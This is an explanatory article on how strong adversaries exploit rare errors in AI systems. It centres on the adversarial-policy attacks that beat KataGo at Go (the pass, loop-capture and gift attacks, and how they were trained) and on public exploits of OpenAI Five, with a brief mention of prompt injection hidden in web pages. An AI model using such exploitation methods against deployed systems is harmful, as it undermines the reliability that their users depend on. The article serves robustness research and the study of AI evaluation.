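# Good Average Steps, Lost Outcomes: How Strong Adversaries Exploit Rare Errors in AI Systems

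## Step quality, outcomes and opponents

An AI system that plays Go, bargains with customers or works through a long job on a computer acts in many small steps, and an evaluator can measure either the steps or the final result. The two measurements usually agree, because systems that choose better moves tend to win more games. They disagree when an opponent looks for the few situations that a system handles badly and steers play towards them. The system can then choose well at almost every step and still lose nearly every time. This is easiest to study in games, which have well-defined moves and a clear winner. It can also happen to any AI system whose mistakes benefit someone else, such as a customer seeking a discount or an attacker who hides instructions in a web page.

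A *step score* is any measure of the quality of single moves or actions. Chess usually uses centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens an engine's evaluation of the position, in hundredths of a pawn. For a computer-using agent, the step score may be the share of steps that a grader marks as correct. The *outcome* is the final result, such as whether a game is won, a task is completed or an attack is resisted. A *blunder* is a single step that turns a good position into a lost or badly damaged one.

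A *strong adversary* is an opponent who searches for situations where a system is weak and steers play towards them. "Strong" refers to this search, so the adversary need not be good at the task itself and may lose to players whom the system beats easily. The system under attack is the *victim*. It is fixed, meaning that it does not learn between games, so a strategy that beat it once will probably beat it again. The *best response* to a fixed opponent is the strategy that gains the most against it.

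### Exploitability

Game theorists have a number for how badly a strategy can fare against a best response. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Such a game has a *value*, the average result a player gets when both sides play perfectly. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a best response gains against it beyond that value, or, in the words of *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), "the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value". Write v for the value of the game to the player, and u(σ, τ) for the player's average result with strategy σ against an opponent's strategy τ. Then

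exploitability of σ = v − (the minimum of u(σ, τ) over every opponent strategy τ)

The minimum is reached against the opponent who harms the player most, which in a zero-sum game is an opponent playing a best response to the player's strategy. Exploitability is never negative, and a perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. The value of the game is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

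| Opponent | Player wins | Tie | Player loses | Player's average per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses uniformly at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always rock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points a game. An opponent who mixes the three choices cannot do better, because a mixture's result is an average of the last three rows.

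Every strategy breaks even on average against the uniform opponent. This includes always playing rock, which has an exploitability of 1 and loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper. You therefore can't distinguish a perfect player from the worst one by their results against uniform opponents, however many games they play.

*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong. The opponent who always plays paper, for example, would lose every game to scissors. So an adversary's poor record against other players is not evidence that it beat the victim by luck. A uniform player never loses on average, but it only breaks even against the player who favours rock, so it misses the 0.25 points a game that a best response would win.

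The same arithmetic applies to current language models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them at matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the symmetric version, perfect play means choosing each action half the time. With reasoning switched on and no random-number tool, Google's Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. The three frontier models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Each action was listed first equally often, so its pooled share was near one half, as perfect play requires. But an opponent who knew the order of the list could have predicted nearly every choice. With the experiment's hypothetical $10 base prize, that opponent would collect about $20 a round, compared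 with an average of $15 for each player when both play perfectly. A random-number tool helped the models follow probabilities specified in the prompt, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose their own.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to check every opponent by hand. Go is too large for that, so the amount one adversary wins is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and a failed search for an adversary does little to show that none exists.

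### The accounting identity

In a two-player, zero-sum game with alternating moves and no chance or hidden information, step scores and outcomes are exactly related. Let V₀ be the value of the starting position for the player under study, meaning the result that player would get if both sides played perfectly from there. Let V₁ be the value after the first move, V₂ the value after the second, and so on up to Vₙ at the end of the game, which is the actual result.

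When the player moves, the value can stay the same or fall. It cannot rise, because it already assumes the player's best move. The size of the fall is the player's *loss* on that move. When the opponent moves, the value to the player can stay the same or rise, and the size of the rise is the opponent's loss. Now add up all the changes over the game:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

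Every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Each change on the left is either minus one of the player's losses or plus one of the opponent's. Therefore

final result = V₀ − (sum of the player's losses) + (sum of the opponent's losses)

A real example is the draft in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The draft is a short game in itself, in which the teams take turns picking their characters before the match. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, mostly against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes using the system to estimate its chance of winning with each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of line-ups, then working backwards to find the best pick at every turn. In the first game of its 2019 match against the world champions,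 OG, the estimate started at 52.8%. The humans' first pick raised it to 65.1%, a loss of 12.3 percentage points for them. Their second and third picks raised it further, and their last two left it unchanged. The system's own picks had no loss, since it always chose the best pick by its own estimates. Its estimated chance of winning at the end of the draft was therefore 52.8% plus the sum of the humans' losses.

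The starting value can also decide a game. At a public match in August 2018, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five, and OpenAI reported that the humans won. OpenAI Five was in a bad position before it had made a single move.

The identity is simpler in a game that allows only a win (+1) or a loss (−1), because every position has a value of +1 or −1 and so every move has a loss of either 0 or 2. Suppose the victim starts from a won position and holds it for a hundred moves. The adversary's moves all have a loss of 0 during this time, however bad they look, because its position is already lost. If the victim then blunders once, the result is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The adversary only has to reach the position where the victim blunders and then avoid blundering back, which takes much less skill than playing the whole game well.

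Nobody knows the true values of positions in chess or Go, so evaluators use a strong program's estimates. The cancellation still works with any estimates, provided that the last one equals the actual result. But if the evaluating program misjudges a position, the fall in value appears some moves later, and a harmless move may be blamed for it. This problem is worst when a program grades its own play, because it is likely to repeat the misjudgments it made while playing. Games of chance need an extra term for luck, which averages out to zero. The calculation is harder still in poker, because the value of a situation depends on how each player would have acted with other cards.

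Reinforcement learning has its own version, the *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). It compares a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy π′. At each step, it takes the *advantage* of the action that π chose, which is the expected reward from taking that action once and then following π′, minus the expected reward from following π′ straight away. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the difference in expected total reward between π and π′ equals the sum of these advantages, averaged over the situations that π itself reaches. Advantages measured in the situations that π′ would reach need not add up to this difference. A course note titled *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the result by separating out the first step and repeating this for the remaining steps, which again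 gives a telescoping sum.

### Three ways a good average can sit beside a lost game

**The score may count moves without weighting them by their effect on the result.** A player who makes 149 sound moves and one blunder in a game of 150 moves has a step score of 99.3%, and loses. Another player might make ten small slips, none of which changes who is winning, and win with a score of 93.3%. The share of sound moves therefore ranks the loser above the winner. Centipawn loss gives a big mistake more weight than a small one, but dividing by 150 moves shrinks the big mistake again, whereas the identity uses the sum of the losses.

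*RSD-Poker* (2026), an audit of a poker-playing method, similarly notes that the average gain or loss over many decisions can be close to zero even when several decisions fall below an acceptable limit, and slightly negative even when none do. A table of graded decisions, however detailed, is not enough to calculate exploitability, which requires a complete strategy and a search over everything an opponent might do.

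**Longer games are more likely to contain an error.** Berner and colleagues report that a chess game usually lasts 80 moves and a Go game 150, while a game of Dota 2 took their system, OpenAI Five, about 20,000 steps. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, 92% of 80-step games and 86% of 150-step games would be free of errors, but only about two in a billion 20,000-step games would be. Yet OpenAI Five won almost all of its games, even though it is very unlikely to have chosen perfectly 20,000 times in a row. We therefore cannot predict much from the error rate without knowing how much harm an error does and whether the player can recover from it.

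*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that separates these quantities for imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the learner departs from the expert's choice in the situations the learner meets, and let u be the most that one departure can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most u × T × ε. The proof is closely related to the identity above, because it switches from expert to learner one step at a time and adds up the differences.

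With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the learner departs from the expert about once per task. If the expert could repair the damage within a step, u is about 1, and the loss is at most about one step's worth. If nobody could repair it, u may be as large as 1,000, and the bound allows for the loss of the entire task. The step score is 99.9% in both cases. In these terms, a blunder is a departure with a large u, and an adversary's goal is to find one.

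**Average step quality may be measured on positions that ordinary opponents produce, while an adversary chooses other positions.** A strong adversary depends on this difference. Researchers beat the Go program KataGo by steering games into a kind of position that seldom arises in normal play.

In a made-up example, a game-playing system makes 150 moves a game and has one weakness. When a game reaches the weakness, the system blunders once and loses; otherwise it plays soundly and wins. Ordinary opponents reach the weakness by chance in one game in 10,000, while an adversary who knows about it reaches it in 95 games out of 100.

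| Invented figures | Ordinary opponents | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games that reach the weakness | 1 in 10,000 | 95 in 100 |
| Games the system wins | 99.99% | 5% |
| Share of sound moves | 99.99993% | 99.4% |

Both columns describe the same system, and only the choice of positions differs. The win rate collapses, while the share of sound moves drops by less than one percentage point and would still look excellent. More ordinary testing would not help much, because the weakness has only about a one in ten chance of appearing at all in 1,000 ordinary games.

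Machine learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for the general problem of a system facing situations in use that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. In imitation learning, the shift arises even without an opponent. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the fact that a learner's own actions affect what it sees next. For example, a program might learn to steer a car in a racing game by copying a skilled driver. The skilled driver stays near the middle of the track, so the training examples contain few views from the edge. If the program makes a small error and drifts toward the edge, it has little to copy there, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further.

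The resulting loss can be large. If ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the *expert* meets, the extra loss over T steps can reach T² × ε, as Ross and colleagues restate the earlier result. Roughly, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is an extra loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only a single step. Some problems do reach this worst case, though many learners do far better in practice. Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which in effect measures errors in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action in each situation recorded along the way, and the learner is retrained on all the data gathered so far.

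A shift that an adversary causes on purpose is worse than one the system drifts into. A drifting car meets whatever situations its own errors produce, some of them harmless, whereas an adversary compares the positions within reach and picks the one that is worst for the system. The adversary makes only half of the moves, so it can reach only positions that the victim's replies allow. Within that limit, a low average error rate over ordinary positions offers almost no protection, because a type of position that makes up one ten-thousandth of ordinary play adds at most one ten-thousandth to the average, even if the system gets it wrong every time.

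### A win rate also averages over opponents

Unlike step scores, a win rate takes account of stakes and length. But it is still an average over whichever opponents the system happened to face, and one large public trial shows how much the choice of opponents can matter.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then announced that anybody could play against the system online from 18 to 21 April. The company wanted to find out "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten", and said it had known that its earlier bot for one-against-one play was vulnerable to clever strategies. Berner and colleagues report that the system played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 (99.4%) and losing 42. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some of them straight after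 a bad draft. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0%, with 4,075 wins and 42 losses.

The distribution of the losses affects it much more. Twenty-nine teams, fewer than one in a hundred, accounted for all 42 losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) noted that one of them won ten games. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the teams with at least one win took 24% of their games, so the system won 76% of its games against them. The 24% somewhat overstates these teams' strength, because it counts only teams that won at least once. Even so, luck does not explain the team with ten wins. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reported that those wins came in a row, which means OpenAI Five's win rate against that team during the run was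 zero. A team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts.

The team's method fits the description of a strong adversary fairly well. ONE Esports attributed the streak to one consistent strategy, split-pushing, in which a team attacks along several paths at once and so avoids the big group fights at which OpenAI Five excelled. Vice's *We Will Win* described players pooling what they learned on Reddit and in chat groups. It quoted the Swedish player Niklas Högström on why they would succeed: "The bots are locked," meaning that the system could not learn from each game as the humans could. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Vice that winning teams never took a fair fight and used every weakness they could find, including some in the few parts of the system that programmers had scripted by hand.

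Decent evidence supports a more favourable reading of the trial. It took 459 games before any human team won. The 115 players who beat the system were very good, with an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, and Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the sort of easy trick that defeats hand-programmed bots. A weakness is less serious if only experts can exploit it. It is also hard to say how much of the winners' success came from steering the system into trouble and how much from playing Dota 2 very well, although OG, the best team in the world, had lost both its games against the system days earlier.

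Developers aware of this problem try to change the opponents during development. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that testing candidate programs against static opponents risks overfitting to those opponents' particular flaws. Whenever their candidates stop improving against the current benchmark opponent, they replace it with the best candidate so far. The new opponent is a harder test, but it is built to play well in general rather than to search for one victim's failures.

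The Dota 2 players conducted such a search by hand over four days. Unlike an automated adversary, they could not run thousands of private practice games against a copy of the system. OpenAI retired the system from competition after the trial, so nobody found out how many of the other 3,192 teams could have learned to split-push.

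## The attack that beat KataGo at Go

Anyone can download KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, and play unlimited private games against it. In 2022 and 2023, when KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, researchers used this access to automate the kind of search that the Dota 2 players had done by hand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting program, which lost to a novice but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at a setting where KataGo was far stronger than any human.

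### Liberties, living groups and passing

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the grid lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe from capture, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it can neither make two eyes nor escape, although its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

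A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the scoring the researchers used, each side gets a point for each of its stones and for each empty point that only its own stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy* gives a probability to each possible next move, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. From the current position, it follows a line of plausible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move on the way there. When choosing the next line, the search favours moves with a good average so far, and moves that the policy rates highly but the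 search has seldom tried. After a set number of *visits* (positions examined), KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value to predict the winner.

More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was about as good as a top-100 European player when it played straight from its policy without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits. They estimated its Elo rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, while the top-ranked human had 3,845. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player will win.

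### Training an opponent for one victim

The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play games against KataGo. They call this *victim-play*, as opposed to self-play. The adversary started from random settings and was much smaller than the strongest KataGo network. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

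The adversary also used tree search, which requires predicting the opponent's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own policy to predict both sides' moves, but KataGo plays nothing like the adversary. So whenever the search reached a position with KataGo to move, it sampled a reply from the policy of a copy of KataGo's network. The researchers allowed themselves to submit any position to the network and read the output, but not to look at its weights.

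This prediction is exact when KataGo plays without search, but only approximate when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, but that multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers mostly used the faster version.

A random player loses nearly every game to a strong one, so it learns little. The researchers therefore trained the adversary first against early, weak snapshots of KataGo's network, which Wu had published, and moved to a later snapshot each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. For most of this second stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before they increased the visits again.

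Wang and colleagues could have beaten KataGo by training a better Go player. To rule out this explanation, they tracked the computing power they used and checked whether the adversary would lose to players KataGo could beat.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search, using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games by securing one corner, letting KataGo surround the rest of the board, leaving a few weak stones scattered in KataGo's area, and then passing. KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

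Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and give KataGo the win. The computer rules remove stones only if they could not survive even if their owner played unlimited moves in a row. These stones therefore stayed on the board. The empty points around them touched both colours and counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points just before the pass that made it lose by about 86.

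Some Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. A commenter on the 2022 forum post *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo had trained under different scoring rules, then withdrew the claim after checking the definitions. One of the researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained under the ones they used. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) adds that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play, so its safety under human scoring is largely luck.

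Other commenters made the better point that the policy is there to suggest moves for the search, and a little search is enough to see what happens if the opponent passes. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman. But according to one commenter, Wu could not make KataGo pass wrongly when it used even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later redid the tests with settings closer to normal match play. The adversary then won 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits, or 88% if it used the accurate prediction that takes more compute. Even with that prediction, it won only 8% at 16 visits. The pass attack is good evidence of a blind spot in the network, but it was hardly a threat to KataGo as people use it.

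The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The patched program was almost as strong as the original, and the pass attack lost all 1,000 games against it. They restarted the training with the patched KataGo as the victim.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary found a different weakness, which remains even when KataGo searches a great deal. It places a small group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures the entire ring.

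The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes an analysis of one such game by Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player. KataGo, with 1,600 visits a move, had an estimated chance of winning above 90% by move 9, because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that any experienced player would judge dead. From move 74 it used these stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which had formed a loop, and it closed in over the next hundred or so moves. At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the loop could no longer escape. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

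If Pelrine's analysis is right, KataGo's entire loss in the accounting identity falls on one of its 149 moves. Ignoring the danger before that move had lost it nothing, because it could still have saved the loop.

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the matches below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
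| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. With only 50 games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 for KataGo. That is less than 14% of KataGo's compute, but still well beyond a hobbyist's budget. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

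The adversary was still a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, another page of the website. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

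KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of a loss. Wang and colleagues found that they typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games they swung wildly first. In one, with 4,096 visits a move, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and back above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. An evaluator who used KataGo to grade its own moves would have seen no problem until the game was almost certainly lost.

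### Why a loop confuses the network

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the attack, Wu attributes the error to a way of counting liberties that works on nearly every group except a large loop. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This gives the right answer if the group branches like a tree. In a loop, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty.

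A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and rarely needed in ordinary games. Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. They are so rare in professional play that a notable case tends to make the Go news. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, are very common and cause no trouble.

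The experiments support at least part of this. When Wang and colleagues broke the loop in positions that had one by changing a stone or two, the network's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the real state of the game barely changed. However, Wu was only a little over 70% confident in his account, and a later test is evidence against convolution being the only cause. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, was vulnerable to the same attack.

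### Why more search helped so little

KataGo would never make a mistake with unlimited search, but with limited search it can correct its network only if it reaches positions where the network's error becomes visible. In this attack, the network misjudges the group until very shortly before the capture. The network also guides the search. Its value output shows no danger, and its policy gives little weight to the moves that would reveal the danger or prevent the capture, so the search spends most of its visits on other moves.

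To see the danger in time, KataGo has to look only a short way ahead by human standards. In 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 8.4 moves between its last chance to win and the capture of the loop. But if each move offers 200 choices, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of eight moves, which is far too many to check without good guidance. A human player doesn't need to check them, because they can see that the group is surrounded and running out of liberties.

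Extra search did help in some positions. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search for longer. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. However, these games came from an older adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against much deeper search and set traps that took about two moves longer to close on average. In five positions from games that this adversary won against KataGo with 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

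More search also slows KataGo down. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, and the adversary still won most of its games. The falling win rate in the table may exaggerate the benefit of search, since the adversary was predicting the replies of a KataGo that does not search. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but Pelrine found that in five of those it had reached a winning position and then lost through its own mistakes, so a more skilful attacker would probably have won more often.

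### Why ratings gave no warning

Elo ratings give each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers is used to predict their results. Winning 97.3% of games against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027), or about 620 Elo points. KataGo was rated about 4,500 with 512 visits and was stronger still with 4,096, so the adversary's rating would be above 5,100, far higher than any human's, even though a beginner beat it twice.

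The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost anyone who plays Go can beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues note that Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger, which would make a cycle involving a player as strong as KataGo unlikely.

The researchers tracked KataGo's strength using ratings from games between versions of KataGo. None of those versions searched for this weakness, and most probably shared it. Self-play has the same limitation. If a network evaluates a looped group as safe, neither side in a game against itself is likely to attack one, so the mistake goes unpunished. Professionals and enthusiasts had also played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

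Stronger networks were not consistently harder for the adversary to beat. The finished adversary beat the strongest network easily but did poorly against a very early, weak snapshot. Pelrine's analysis of games from the middle of the training suggests a possible reason. When the weak network was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save its group.

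### Other Go programs and human attackers

The researchers next tried the adversary, without retraining, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs. An earlier, weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

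A program can still be vulnerable even if a transferred attack rarely beats it. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong against other programs. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with loops and found that all three misjudged the loops as badly as KataGo did. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, whereas the adversary had won about one in sixteen against Leela Zero with up to 40,000.

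Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which ran a customised KataGo and was the strongest program available there at the time. In the fifteenth he captured the loop as usual, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually anyone.

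The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most readers could not repeat his wins. The attack requires enough skill to keep a small group alive, surround the ring and hold enough of the rest of the board. But other players have since used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

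### Was it a fair fight, and was it only a bug?

One commenter on the same post objected that a human had not really outplayed KataGo, because the human had carried out a strategy found in a training run that used up to 14% of KataGo's compute. The post's author compared this to preparing for a chess match against former world champion Magnus Carlsen by studying his games with a computer, which nobody considers cheating. The commenter replied that playing millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen would be a borderline case.

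The objection is reasonable if the question is who plays better Go. Nobody has trained an adversary against a frozen human professional, so we can't tell from the experiment whether KataGo is easier to exploit than a person. But the experiment was designed to find out whether KataGo had a weakness that an opponent could use repeatedly, and a specialised opponent is the right test of that. A deployed program is often just as exposed, because attackers can practise on their own copy, or on a similar program, for as long as they like. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 without access to its inner workings.

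The loop works against the top programs even when they use a very large amount of search, wins games consistently, and does not depend on any exact sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues argue that this combination distinguishes it from the many earlier bugs in Go programs. Go programs used to misread *ladders*, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, and Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's inputs. He dealt with one notoriously complicated opening by adding many of its variations to the training data. Wang and colleagues found the loop only after patching the pass attack, which shows that removing one weakness can leave a worse one in place. Working separately, researchers at DeepMind beat a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows, in 65% of games when it had 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues regard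 that as a distinct exploit.

Some specialists in multi-agent systems had the opposite complaint, that the result was not new, because textbooks already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The researchers answered that most of the machine learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. Theory had not established how hard it would be to find such a weakness in a program this strong, or how badly the program would lose.

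If KataGo's mishandling of loops is only a bug, training on enough looped positions should fix it. Wu began adding such positions to KataGo's training in mid-December 2022.

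## Three attempts to repair Go programs

By the end of 2023, KataGo had been trained for a year on looped positions and no longer lost to the adversary that had beaten it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the repaired program and two others they had built themselves. All three programs lost, mostly to new versions of the loop. Several of the researchers had worked on the original attack, and they reused its training method.

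They expected Go programs to be among the easier AI systems to repair. The programs are far stronger than humans on average, an adversary can only play legal moves, and anyone who understands the loop attack can quickly teach a novice to stop it.

### What counts as robust

Any program that plays imperfectly will lose to a better one, so losing does not by itself show that a program is fragile. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness.

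A program is *human-robust* if it makes no game-losing blunder that an ordinary player would avoid. The precise definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can hand some of the program's moves to a human of ordinary skill. The program fails if that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can stop an adversary from using those stones later. They lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

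*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a chosen win rate against the victim while using no more compute per move than the victim does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment gives only an upper limit. For a win rate of 50%, one upper limit is the compute used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against the original. The researchers therefore report the compute used to train an adversary as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim.

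*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers played each program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A program that needs more extra search to beat an adversary than to beat its own copy is bad at correcting its mistakes by searching more.

### Practising on hand-made positions

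Wu's repair barely changed KataGo's self-play. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games started from hand-written positions based on the loop attack. Go players online then found other arrangements of the loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

In May 2023, after five months of this practice, Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the latest network and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of the special training.

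The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But retraining that adversary with 8% of the compute used for the defence brought its win rate back up to 92%, and its new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one. More search reduced the retrained adversary's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained an adversary from an early snapshot of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use loops. They hoped it would explore more widely, and it found what they call the *gift attack*, which exploits a weakness unrelated to loops. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to set up capturing one back. But the *superko* rule forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary has arranged the stones so that,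 without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, calls the move inexplicable. The gift adversary trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of their games when KataGo had 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

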